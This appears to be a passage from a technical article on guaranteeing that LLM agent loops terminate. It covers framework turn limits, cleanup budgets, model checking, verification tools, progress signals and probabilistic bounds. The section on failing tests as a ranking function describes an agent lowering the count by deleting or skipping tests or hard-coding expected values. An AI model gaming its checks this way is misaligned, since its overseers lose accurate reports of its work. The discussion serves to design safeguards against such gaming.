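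The limit is thus a poor guide to the number of tool calls. The number of model calls it allows also depends on unrelated code. In the simplest agent, each model call and each round of tools takes one super-step, so a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls. If the developer adds a function that runs before each model call, such as one that trims the context, each cycle takes three super-steps and the limit allows only 16 model calls. The forum answer recommends separate limits on model calls and tool calls, with the super-step limit set far above them to catch runaway bugs.

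LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* gives LangGraph's default limit as 25, and LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* shows a developer raising it to 1,000. The default of 10 for OpenAI's kit comes from a copy of the version 0.6.0 documentation hosted by Tessl, a software company. Since defaults can change between versions, a developer who relies on a limit should set it explicitly.

Whether a limit covers helper agents depends on how they start. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a handoff, in which one agent transfers the conversation to another, as one more pass through the same loop, so the turn limit covers both agents even if they hand the task back and forth. But the limit applies to a single run, so if a tool starts a separate run of another agent, that run gets a new counter. LangGraph has a similar gap, because a tool call adds at most one super-step to the main agent's count even if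 the tool runs a whole subagent. In AutoGen, a limit on a team's messages covers all its members, while CrewAI's limit applies to each agent separately. A developer who needs to limit the total across agents generally has to write code to track it.

### The cost of stopping in the middle

Stopping an agent at an arbitrary moment can leave things worse than they were before the run. If the repair agent has renamed a function but hasn't yet updated the files that call it, stopping leaves a program that doesn't compile. If it has rented a server, the charges continue. The agent may also have found the cause of the bug but recorded it only in its context, which is lost when the run ends.

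Users of these frameworks have lost work in this way. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an agent that reached its turn limit while calling tools. The developer couldn't retrieve the last tool result, even though the agent seemed to have completed part of the work. When the developer caught the error and allowed one more iteration, the same error occurred. According to documentation hosted by Tessl, the exception can carry data from the run. OpenAI's guide also shows how to return a prepared message, such as a notice that the agent could not finish within the turn limit. In LangGraph, a developer can save the state after every super-step and read it back after the error.

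Saved state also lets the developer resume the run with a higher limit, which is useful when a person looks at the partial result and decides it is worth continuing. But a scaffold that resumes automatically after every error breaks the assumption that nothing resets the counter.

A better approach is to reserve part of the budget for cleanup and a report. The scaffold ends ordinary work at a limit below the hard one. Without calling the model, it then restores half-finished files, releases locks, shuts down rented servers and saves the tool results. After that, it makes one last model call, without tools, to ask for a summary of what the agent tried and found. If that call fails, the scaffold sends the user a fixed message instead.

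The reserve for the last call has to grow during the run, because the summary call reads the whole context. In the example with 5,000 starting tokens and 2,000 more per turn, a summary after 10 turns reads 25,000 tokens, but one after 97 turns reads 199,000. Before each ordinary turn, the scaffold should check that the remaining budget covers both that turn and a summary afterwards. With a budget of 10 million input tokens, this rule ends ordinary work after 97 turns, and the summary brings the total to 9,996,000 tokens. Without the reserve, the agent could have taken one more ordinary turn.

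The cleanup must also be certain to end. It should be a fixed list of actions, each with a time limit, and the model must have no way to return from cleanup to ordinary work. The pair (phase, steps left) is then a ranking function, with ordinary work as phase 1 and cleanup as phase 0. Letting the agent go back to work, even to fix one more thing, would break the proof in the same way as the replan tool.

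Cleanup code also doesn't run if the machine hosting the scaffold loses power. For resources that cost money, the safest arrangement is an expiry time that the provider enforces, so that a rented server shuts down after an hour unless the scaffold renews it. The private copy that lets a monitor hold edits back also helps protect files. If the scaffold updates the real repository only when the tests pass, a sudden stop loses the unfinished work but leaves the user's program unchanged.

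## What can be proved about a scaffold before it runs?

A ranking function proves that a loop ends, but somebody has to find one. A model checker automatically searches for mistakes in a whole system. It takes a finite description of the system and a temporal formula, and explores every possible behaviour for one that violates the formula. If it finds one, it prints that run as a counterexample. Model checking can establish, before an agent makes its first paid call, that every run will end whatever the language model replies. But the result depends on the accuracy of the finite description, and most of the tools researchers have built for agents check something weaker than termination.

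### The repair agent as a graph

A full state of the repair agent includes its files and its context, so there are far too many states to explore. A model checker needs a simplified version that keeps only what matters to the question. For termination without a turn limit, five states are enough:

- Ask: the scaffold calls the language model and receives a reply;
- Run: the scaffold runs the tools that the reply requests;
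- Check: the scaffold runs the test suite because the reply reports success;
- Solved and GaveUp: the end states, which repeat for ever.

From Ask, the scaffold moves to Run, Check or GaveUp, depending on the reply. Run leads back to Ask. Check leads to Solved if the suite passes and back to Ask if it fails.

This graph records which replies are possible but not which are likely. The model checker follows all three arrows out of Ask, as if an opponent were choosing the reply. Dantas and colleagues describe the language model in such a graph as a "non-deterministic oracle". *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as an either/or statement in each agent's description. If an agent may approve a document or ask for revisions, the checker explores both, even if a particular language model would nearly always approve. This is pessimistic, but a property that passes the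 check holds for every language model, including any the developer switches to later.

The alternative is to include the actual language model in the check. The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) sends the model a prompt for each state and follows only the action it returns. This produces a smaller graph and can support claims about one model's competence. The method requires that the model give identical outputs for identical prompts and that each decision depend only on the current state. It suits agents poorly because an agent's prompt contains the growing history of the run, so its states never repeat. Each new model version would also need a new check.

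The checker tests AF *ended* by deleting the end states and looking for a cycle that the start state can reach. This works because an infinite run through a finite graph must repeat a state, so a run can avoid the end states forever only if such a cycle exists. In the repair agent, the checker finds Ask → Run → Ask, so AF *ended* fails. The counterexample is a run in which the language model requests a tool on every turn. A second cycle, Ask → Check → Ask, repeats if the model keeps reporting success while the suite keeps failing.

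Dantas and colleagues explain that for other liveness formulas, the checker must first translate the formula's negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the infinite runs that violate the formula. It then combines this machine with the graph and looks for a cycle that the machine accepts. For G (request → F reply), that would be a path to an unanswered request followed by a cycle without a reply. A safety violation is simpler to show because a finite path to a bad state is enough.

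The same graph satisfies AG EF *ended*, since every state has a path to an end state, but the language model may never follow such a path.

### Assuming that the model will eventually stop

Fairness assumptions rule out unrealistic endless runs, and they can be weak or strong. Weak fairness requires an action to happen eventually if it stays available without interruption. Strong fairness requires this even if the action is available only intermittently, as long as it keeps becoming available again. The repair agent can give up only at Ask, so giving up is available intermittently in the loop Ask → Run → Ask. Strong fairness therefore rules out repeating this loop forever, while weak fairness does not. Every cycle in the graph goes through Ask, so AF *ended* passes if the developer assumes strong fairness for giving up.

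Engineers routinely make such assumptions about ordinary systems. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a collection of proof tasks about real system specifications, includes a theorem that no processor in a memory system waits forever. The theorem assumes weak fairness for each processor's steps in general, and strong fairness for one start-up step and for acquiring each of two locks. An engineer can justify an assumption about a lock by inspecting the lock. For example, a lock that serves processors in order of arrival cannot pass over one forever.

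Nothing about a language model justifies assuming that it will eventually stop if it keeps getting the chance. Its reply depends on its context, and it has no mechanism for counting how often it has passed up the chance to stop. It also doesn't face the same choice each time, because every turn lengthens the context, and a context full of failed attempts may make another attempt more likely. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that correct looping needs "a guarantee that sampling cannot furnish". In its example, a language model that controls its own loop over a list of web pages fetches one page twice, leaves out another or stops early. The argument is about guarantees, so it doesn't show how often a good model makes these mistakes. A developer can estimate that from data, but an estimated probability of stopping doesn't prove that every run will stop.

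Fairness also does not guarantee AF Solved, because the language model can give up on the first turn. If the developer removes that option and assumes strong fairness for both reporting success and passing the suite, AF Solved holds. But assuming strong fairness for passing the suite means assuming that a suite the scaffold keeps checking will eventually pass, which is nearly the same as the conclusion.

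Fairness assumptions about the scaffold's own actions are more reasonable. The five-state graph leaves out the possibility that a tool never returns. To include it, the developer adds an arrow from Run to itself, which represents a tool that is still running. The checker then finds a new endless run in which the agent never leaves Run. If the scaffold has a timeout, the action "stop waiting" stays available once the timer expires, so weak fairness is enough to guarantee that the agent leaves Run. The developer can justify this fairness assumption from the way the operating system handles timers, provided that the machine keeps running.

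### What a turn counter changes

With a limit of thirty turns, each state also includes the number of turns the agent has finished, from 0 to 29. Every completed turn raises this number, and the thirtieth leads to Stopped unless the run has already ended as Solved or GaveUp. The only cycles left are in the end states and in the waiting that the timeout handles, so AF *ended* now passes without any assumption about the language model.

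| Property | No limit | No limit, strong fairness for giving up | Limit of thirty turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG EF *ended* | passes | passes | passes |
| AF *ended* | fails | passes | passes |
| AF Solved | fails | fails | fails |
| EF Solved | passes | passes | passes |

AF Solved, the property that every run eventually reaches Solved, still fails with the counter. The shortest counterexample is a run in which the language model gives up immediately. If the developer forbids giving up, the checker finds a run with thirty useless edits that ends in Stopped.

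A pass for EF Solved in the last row of the table does not guarantee that the real agent can succeed. The check passes because the graph lets every test run either pass or fail, so the graph has a successful path even if the bug is impossible to fix. When a graph includes behaviours that the real agent lacks, checking a claim about every path can produce a false alarm but cannot miss a violation. For a claim that something is possible, those extra behaviours can make a false claim pass.

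Counters add states to the graph. The graph without a limit has five states, and the graph with a thirty-turn limit has 3 × 30 + 3 = 93. Two such agents running in parallel can be in 90 × 90 = 8,100 combinations of unfinished states, and five agents in about 5.9 billion. A budget of 10 million tokens, counted one token at a time, would multiply the states of a single agent by millions. Developers therefore count in coarser units and set small bounds. With bounds on the length of each message queue, Xia and colleagues checked protocols for teams of three to seven agents. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every check took under a minute.

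A developer can also check the agent with a limit of three turns instead of thirty. This often exposes the same mistakes, but it proves nothing about the larger limit, whereas the ranking function N − t proves termination for every limit N. *TLAPS-Bench* gives an example of incomplete proof in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to show that a property always holds in a database protocol. The model proposed a condition and tested it on simulated runs of a small version, but it didn't prove that every step preserves it.

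### Checks on workflow graphs

Many agent frameworks already store an agent's control flow as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and each arrow is a permitted transition. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, extract these graphs automatically from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit, so the developer doesn't have to describe the agent a second time. Their tool then runs six structural checks:

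1. the start has a path to every exit;
2. every node that a run can reach has a path to some exit;
3. every node except an exit has an outgoing arrow;
4. every arrow out of a routing node has a condition;
5. the graph contains a human approval step, if the developer requires one;
6. every tool node names its tools.

In one example, the developer of an email agent adds a drafting step for ordinary messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent emails still go out, but ordinary ones silently stop at the draft. A test would expose this only if it included an ordinary email. The third check always finds the dead end and prints the path to it.

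The second check comes closest to testing termination, but it tests whether an end state always remains reachable (AG EF *ended*), not whether every run reaches one (AF *ended*). It catches a loop with no exit, such as a brainstorming workflow in which the agents take turns forever. The repair agent without a turn limit passes because Ask has an arrow to GaveUp.

Agentproof also checks temporal rules against every path through the graph, but it accepts only rules in the safety fragment of temporal logic. The notation can mislead, because the rule "a → F b" fails only if a happens a second time before b does. A workflow that deploys a program once and never gets approval therefore satisfies "deploy → F approve". Another form requires b within k steps of a. A developer could use it to require an exit within a hundred steps, but the graph has no turn counter, so any loop would violate the rule,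 even if the scaffold limits the loop.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote with deliberate defects. It found structural defects in five and a missing human approval step in ten. The tool can therefore detect such defects, but the test doesn't measure how common they are. Speed is not an obstacle, since the structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes and the test workflows had only 5 to 12.

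The Soteria system, by He and colleagues, checks its plans for a related property called progress. Each step of a plan has conditions that select the next step, and an automatic verifier called Dafny proves that these conditions cover every case. If the airline plan had one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for those more than 24 hours old, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the agent stuck, so Dafny would reject the plan. This check finds dead ends, but a plan that looped forever could pass it. Soteria checks policies, including required follow-up actions, at the points where a plan ends, so those checks would also miss a path that never ends.

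*λ_A* (2026) presents a mathematical language for describing agents and a checker that warns about problems in their configurations. One rule reports a loop if every branch leads back to the beginning and nothing else ends it. Another reports a group chat that has neither a limit on turns or rounds nor a message that ends it. According to a theorem in the paper, every error the checker reports is a real defect. But a configuration that passes these rules may still never terminate. For example, the second rule gives no warning about a group chat whose only exit is a closing message that a language model must write, although the model may never write it.

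### Proofs about steps and checks of recorded runs

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, describe agent workflows in the proof checker Lean. Their library has three layers:

- **Structure.** Lean checks, for instance, that no step reads a variable that no earlier step could have written.
- **Meaning.** Each step has preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. In one faulty workflow, the answering step expects fields called "passages" and "summary", but the step before it produces only "snippets".
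- **Recorded runs.** Lean, ordinary programs or a language model acting as judge examine a finished run to find the step that went wrong.

The second layer rests on the axiom that if the preconditions of a language model's step hold, some result satisfies its postconditions. This means that the step can succeed, which is a claim of possibility like EF. A workflow that passes therefore fits together if every step succeeds. The axiom doesn't imply that any step will succeed, or that a loop of such steps will end.

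The axiom is also logically risky because, as printed, it applies even to a step whose postcondition is impossible. Lean could derive a contradiction from such a step, and then prove anything. The method's safety therefore depends on sensible annotations, most of which a language model writes. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 annotations by hand and found 36 mistakes. Correcting them changed none of the verdicts.

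The evidence that these checks find real defects is fairly good. On 50 hard software-repair problems, agents built on five language models solved 58% with workflows that had passed the second layer and 43% with workflows that had failed it. However, each group had only three workflows, and the groups might have differed in other ways. A repair experiment gives more direct evidence. One failing workflow consisted of steps that had no access to the earlier conversation, although their instructions referred to it. After Wang and colleagues replaced them with steps that had access, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 52% to 62%.

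*AgentVerify* comes closer to liveness in its specification, which includes a rule that every tool request gets a response. Its formal description treats the language model as an unpredictable choice. In the experiments, however, its analyser checks the record of one finished run at a time. A pass shows that the requests in that run got responses, but does not prove anything about later runs. A developer also has to map the scaffold's events by hand to about 120 abstract states. On 15 synthetic scenarios, analysis of complete records was 87% accurate, while a simpler check of each action separately was 80% accurate. The difference was not statistically significant.

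### Finding unbounded loops in real code

The structural checks in Agentproof accept a loop if it has an exit. Hou and colleagues ask whether anything other than the language model's decision forces the loop to end. Their tool, IAL-Scan, searches an agent's Python source code in four stages for what they call infinite agentic loops.

1. **Translation.** The tool converts the code into a common list of facts, called an intermediate representation. The facts record loops, model and tool calls, data that grows, limits and exits. They also include behaviour that a framework hides, such as a transition in LangGraph or a handoff between agents.
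2. **Dependence graph.** It connects these facts in a graph that shows which step can lead to which, and which conditions control each loop.
3. **Search for cycles.** It looks for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. It leaves out exits and limits at this stage, because they show how repetition might stop. It keeps a cycle only if the agent can reach it and if it repeats agent actions, costly calls or growth in stored data.
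4. **Test of limits.** It works out what decides whether the loop continues, such as a model reply, a tool result or an error. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. If an outer loop keeps restarting an inner agent, a turn limit on the inner agent is not enough.

This method would ignore the repair agent's arrow to GaveUp, because the language model controls it, and would report the cycle between Ask and Run. In effect, the method searches for violations of AF *ended* without assuming fairness.

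The main example is a function in bisheng, an open-source project, that sends requests to Moonshot's models. After each call, the function reads the finish reason, a field that records why the model stopped writing, and calls the model again if the field is "tool calls". If the model requested a web search, the function first adds the request and a tool message to the conversation, which makes the next call longer and more expensive.

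IAL-Scan records the loop, the costly model call, the growing conversation, and an exit that it marks as dependent on the model. It finds no limit on tool calls or time. The code contains a "break" instruction, but it exits only an inner loop over the tools in one reply. If the model requests only some other tool, the function calls the model again with exactly the same conversation, so a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would never leave the outer loop.

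Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories of agents built with eight frameworks. It found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then checked each candidate and could discard it but not add new ones, which left 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had an effective limit that the tool had missed, such as a default of three iterations.

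| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that restart the loop without a limit | 7 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

Retry loops were the most common pattern. In a project called LiteRAG, the agent asks a language model for a plan, and asks again whenever it can't parse the plan or rejects it. A model that keeps producing malformed plans would keep the loop running forever.

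Hou and colleagues also compared IAL-Scan with two simpler methods on the 264 projects that had candidates. All three used GPT-5.5.

| Method | Reports | Confirmed failures covered, out of 68 | Average tokens per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 4,200 |
| OpenAI's coding agent Codex | 140 | 50 | 141,900 |
| GPT-5.5 reading one file at a time | 183 | 23 | 18,100 |

This comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 failures are the ones it found. The researchers also limited the other methods to save money. Codex hit a three-minute time limit or an error in 75 projects, and the file-by-file method covered only 12,958 of the 34,634 Python files. The difference in cost is still large, and a developer could run IAL-Scan on every change to the code.

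To look for missed cases, the researchers reviewed 239 places in the code that only the simpler methods had reported. Seven were real failures, so IAL-Scan had found 68 of the 75 known failures in these projects. Nobody checked the remaining 6,285 projects this way, so the true total is unknown.

The tool's reports also vary from run to run. In three runs, the first part of the analysis produced the same 340 candidates, but the language model discarded different ones, so the reports covered 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. With other language models as the filter, coverage fell to between 41 and 54. A developer who would rather read false alarms than miss a loop could skip the filter and review all the candidates, which averaged fewer than two per project across the 264 projects.

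The 47 projects make up about 0.7% of the repositories, but this figure does not measure how often agents loop endlessly. Hou and colleagues confirmed the failures by reading code, not by making the agents loop, so the language model might always stop some of these loops in practice. The study also excluded livelocks that are not visible in the code. If the repair agent had a limit of a million turns and changed a date format back and forth until it reached that limit, IAL-Scan would report nothing.

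### From the checked graph to the deployed program

A model checker proves a property of a graph, but the deployed program may behave differently. *BenchShield* (2026), which protects agent benchmark scores from tampering, says its model checks validate "the model and its interactions, not the concrete benchmark backend". The model leaves out details such as individual system calls because including them would make the check unmanageable.

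For termination, the most dangerous omission is a path that exists in the code but not in the graph. If the graph counts every turn but the real scaffold skips the counter after malformed tool calls, the checker proves AF *ended* for the graph, but the program can still loop forever. Extracting the graph from the code reduces this risk, but extraction also introduces errors. For example, Agentproof recognizes a human approval step in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the step's name. Some frameworks also let a program change its graph during a run, for instance by adding an agent. Xavier and colleagues point out that the earlier result may then no longer hold.

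The language model can also cause a mismatch if the proof assumes that the model follows a plan. Xia and colleagues put each agent's verified steps into its prompt. A monitor rejects messages and locks that the protocol doesn't declare, but it doesn't enforce the order of the steps. All 48 protocols had passed the check for deadlock, yet 8.8% of the runs in one experiment deadlocked because agents took steps in the wrong order. Verification still helped in a separate comparison under the same monitor, where deadlock or livelock occurred in 14.1% of runs with verified protocols and 31.1% of runs with unverified ones. Xia and colleagues did not check liveness properties such as guaranteed termination.

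One remedy is to make the scaffold enforce the plan, as Soteria's strict mode does. Another is to generate each agent's program from a single description of the whole workflow. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) uses this approach to rule out deadlock by construction, but it does not handle language-model calls that never return, a problem it leaves for future work.

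Developers can also test whether the real program matches the graph. *RECEIPT* (2026) does this for a protocol that governs how an agent controls another running program, which may exit between any two steps. Two model checkers explored every order of events in the protocol and found that it violated five of seven required properties without its rules and none with them. They also confirmed that the rules still allowed useful actions, such as replying to a live program, so the protocol wasn't safe merely because it blocked everything. *RECEIPT* then reports tests with real processes and no language model. In 17 of these tests, four of the forbidden orders of events occurred when the corresponding rule was missing, and the tests passed once the rule was in place.

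The repair agent's developer can do something similar at almost no cost by replacing the language model with a short script that reproduces the counterexamples. One script requests a tool on every turn, another sends only malformed calls, and a third always reports success while the test suite fails. A fourth test uses a tool that never returns. Each run should end as Stopped by turn thirty, or earlier if a timeout can also end the run. If a run continues past turn thirty, the scaffold has a path missing from the graph.

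## Can progress, or the chance of finishing, be measured?

A turn counter guarantees that a run will end, but it falls at the same rate whether the repair agent is one edit from success or has no idea what is wrong. To stop hopeless runs early and let promising ones continue, a scaffold needs a measure of progress or an estimate of the chance of finishing. Both exist and can save money, but neither has yet replaced the fixed limit as the guarantee that a run ends.

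### Failing tests as a ranking function

The number of failing tests can't serve as a ranking function for the repair agent, because a ranking function has to fall at every step and reading a file leaves the number unchanged. It otherwise looks suitable, since it is a whole number, it can't go below zero, and at zero the task appears to be done.

A good repair can temporarily raise the number of failing tests. Suppose 12 tests fail because the program uses an outdated date library, and the only fix is to replace it. Replacing it breaks every module that called the old library, so the count rises to 40 before it drops to zero. A scaffold that allowed only edits that lower the count would block this repair.

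The agent can also lower the count without fixing anything. It can delete a failing test, mark it as skipped, or write code that returns exactly the value the test expects. The requirement that the test files stay intact rules out the first two but not the third. The scaffold would need extra tests that the agent can't see to catch hard-coded values.

A developer can still build a valid ranking function around the count by adding a patience counter. The scaffold stores m, the lowest number of failing tests so far, and s, the number of turns the agent has left to beat that record. A turn that beats the record lowers m and resets s to its maximum, K. Any other turn lowers s by one, and the run ends when s reaches zero. The pair (m, s) therefore falls lexicographically on every turn. A run that starts with 12 failing tests and K = 10 can last at most 12 × 10 = 120 turns.

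This rule gives more turns to an agent that keeps improving, but the proof still depends on a counter that the scaffold lowers by itself. An agent that deleted one failing test every ten turns would get all 120 turns.

Another option is to score each change. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, gives the example of adding 3 points for each newly passing test and subtracting 5 for each regression (a passing test that now fails). The unequal weights help reveal a livelock in which each edit fixes one test and breaks another. Each such edit scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the total keeps falling, whereas equal weights would leave it unchanged. But the score also penalizes useful changes that temporarily break tests. A rewrite that breaks four tests and then makes six pass scores −20 + 18 = −2, the same as an edit that fixes one test and breaks another, although two more tests now pass.

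### Signs that an agent is going in circles

Scaffolds can also look for signs of repetition. Each of the common signals can raise a false alarm and can miss a real loop.

| Signal | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool call several times | Running the test suite after every edit | Calls that differ slightly, such as a formula with the constant 3121, then 3122 |
| The same call with the same result | Checking whether a long build has finished | An error message that contains the current time |
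| No change to the files for several turns | Reading the code before the first edit | A date format that changes back and forth |
| A return to an earlier version of the files | Undoing a bad edit | Useless edits that each add a new comment |
| No new record for K turns | A repair that takes many steps | Deleting the failing tests one by one |

A scaffold can catch the date-format livelock by checking whether the files have returned to an earlier state. After each turn, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the files, and compares it with the earlier ones. The second edit restores the original files, so the hash matches. An ordinary undo also produces a match, so the scaffold should probably wait until the same state appears a third time. Even then, the match is only evidence of a loop, because the context has changed since the last time and the new information may lead the model to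 try something else.

Patience windows cause more false alarms in long runs. Suppose a competent agent has a 30% chance of setting a new record on each turn, whatever happened before. The chance that it goes ten turns without one is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if the agent sets 12 records by fixing 12 tests one at a time, the chance of a ten-turn gap before at least one of them is about 29%. A patience of 20 turns lowers this to about 1% but doubles the number of turns a stuck agent wastes after its last success.

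Because the signals are unreliable, the scaffold should respond at first in ways that do little harm if a signal is wrong. It can notify the model that the model has restored the same files three times, or prompt the user to choose whether to continue. It can leave forced stops to the patience counter and the turn limit.

### Stopping when the answer stops changing

Many tasks have no test suite. If the agent is writing an answer, the scaffold can check whether the text's meaning has stopped changing. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a loop in which a Writer agent drafts an answer and a Critic agent comments on it, for up to six rounds.

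After each round, a small local model converts the draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. If eₜ is the embedding of draft t, the distance between two consecutive drafts is

dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁),

which is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The loop stops when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. One round would not be enough, because the distances are noisy. They shrank on average, but in only about 5% of runs did they fall at every round.

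An earlier version of the project made the much stronger claim that each revision is a contraction, meaning that revising any two drafts brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated revision would then approach the same final draft from any starting point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved such a factor for a language model, which may also revise the same draft differently each time. The remaining termination theorem relies on the cap of six rounds, which no setting can switch off, and the distance rule can only end the loop sooner.

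The main test used 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several passages. A small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, played both agents and also scored each draft from 0 to 1 after being given the correct answer. The test applied every stopping rule to the same recorded drafts, so differences between the rules don't come from random variation in the drafts.

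| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full rule, which also scores every draft | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the Critic approves | 6.0 | no change | none |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

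The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens at similar measured quality. However, the study could not establish that quality was no worse, because the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02, the largest Shrivastava would accept. The full rule stopped earlier but used more than twice as many tokens as the six-round loop, because it required a judgement every round. Asking a model, the Critic, whether the work was good enough saved no tokens here, because its approval never ended a run early.

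These results are better evidence that six rounds were too many than that embedding distance is a good signal. A simple limit of three rounds saved more tokens at the same quality, and the first draft did at least as well as the sixth. HotpotQA answers are short, so revision could add little. The comparison could differ for a long report, where each round contributes material.

A stable answer may also not be the best one. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the draft grew from 16 words to 162 in four rounds. The distance rule then stopped the process at a draft that scored 0.62, although the previous draft had scored 0.64 and a later one would have scored 0.66.

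Choosing the best round gained 0.115, far more than any practical rule, but a working scaffold can't do this because the scoring needs the correct answer. Part of the gain may also come from noise, since the same noisy scores were used to select the best draft and to measure it. If six equally good drafts received scores with independent random errors of standard deviation 0.09, picking the highest would raise the average score by about 0.11 with no real improvement.

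### The probability of repeated failure

No scaffold can guarantee that every run reaches Solved, but a developer may be satisfied if nearly every run does. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability at least p, whatever happened before. Then

probability of k failures in a row ≤ (1 − p)ᵏ.

The proof multiplies each attempt's probability of failure, given that all earlier attempts failed, and each factor is at most 1 − p. With p = 0.2, the chance of ten failures in a row is at most 11%, and the chance of 21 is below 1%. A path on which every attempt fails is still possible, so AF Solved is still false, but that path has probability zero. In mathematical terms, the process succeeds almost surely.

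The words "whatever happened before" are essential. It isn't enough for every attempt to have some chance of success, because the chances may shrink. If an agent succeeds with probability 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on, the probability that it never succeeds is exactly 1/2. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, it eventually succeeds with probability 1, but the average number of attempts is infinite. An agent whose context fills up with its own failures could plausibly have shrinking chances like these.

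An average success rate is not enough either. If ten attempts each succeed 20% of the time but always succeed or fail together, the chance that all ten fail is 80%, compared with 11% if they were independent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for security rules. For example, a detector of personal data may have some chance of error on every call, and the errors may be correlated. The paper's method computes an upper limit on the probability of a rule violation, and this limit holds whatever the correlations are. A similar worst-case limit on the chance that all ten attempts fail would be 80%.

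### Progress on average

Ranking functions have a probabilistic version, the ranking supermartingale, which only has to fall on average. It assigns each state a number V that is never negative. While the run is open, the expected value after the next step, given everything so far, must be lower by at least some fixed ε > 0:

E[V(next state) | run so far] ≤ V(current state) − ε.

Each step lowers the expected value of V by at least ε, and V can't go below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most V(start)/ε.

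This allows the number of failing tests to rise now and then. Suppose that on each turn the repair agent fixes one test with probability 0.5, breaks one with probability 0.2 and otherwise changes nothing. The count falls by 0.3 per turn on average, so a run that starts with 12 failing tests takes at most 12/0.3 = 40 turns on average. A single run may take much longer, and the average alone shows only that the chance of needing 400 turns or more is at most 10%.

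A developer can prove that V falls in a program that flips a coin, because the probabilities are part of the code. The figures 0.5 and 0.2 aren't in the scaffold's code, so somebody has to measure them. They must also hold in every state. If the agent fixes eleven tests but can't fix the twelfth, the count of failing tests stays at one, and the bound of 40 turns fails even though the average over earlier turns was high.

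### The 4/δ result

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, apply this sort of reasoning to a pipeline in which a language model writes a program and proves it correct. In four stages, the model generates code, gets it to compile, finds its loop invariants and submits everything to an automatic solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, and after a failure, the pipeline repeats the stage.

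One stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the whole pipeline takes

1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ.

With δ = 0.5, that is 8 attempts. By the theorem, the pipeline also finishes almost surely for any δ above zero. Both results follow from the assumptions.

The paper also gives a bound on the probability of very long runs, but the bound is wrong as stated. It limits the probability of needing more than k attempts to at most α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where α is a constant that the proof specifies. For δ = 0.1 and k = 97, this gives at most about 0.15%, yet about 1% of runs in the paper's simulation took 97 attempts or more. A run exceeds k attempts if at most three of the first k succeed, and the formula does not account for the many different points at which those successes can fall. A developer who set a timeout from the published formula would cut off several times as many runs as expected.

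Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 simulated trials that all finished, with averages very close to 4/δ. But each trial only added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without running a language model, so the simulation doesn't test whether language models follow that distribution. The whole experiment used about a tenth of a second of computing time. They leave trials with real models to future work and acknowledge that δ may drift, for example as the context fills up.

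Stages can also differ in difficulty. If three stages succeed 90% of the time and the fourth 10% of the time, using the average δ of 0.7 gives an estimate of 5.7 attempts. The true expected number is 3 × 1/0.9 + 1/0.1, or about 13.3. Using the lowest value, 0.1, gives an upper bound of 40, which is valid but far too high to be a useful forecast.

### Tasks that the agent cannot do

The δ values the paper takes from earlier studies, between 0.36 and 0.88, are average success rates over whole collections of tasks. Such an average can hide tasks on which the agent never succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 0.2 probability of success per attempt on 90% of tasks and no chance on the other 10%. It would score 18% on a benchmark with one attempt per task. The table compares the results predicted by a constant 18% success rate with the actual results for this agent.

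| Failures so far | Chance of this many failures at a constant 18% | True chance | Chance that the task is impossible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 37% | 39% | 25% | 15% |
| 10 | 14% | 20% | 51% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 11% | 91% | 2% |

The fourth column uses Bayes' rule. An impossible task always produces ten failures, while a possible one does so with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107. After ten failures, the chance that the task is impossible is therefore

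0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.107) ≈ 0.51.

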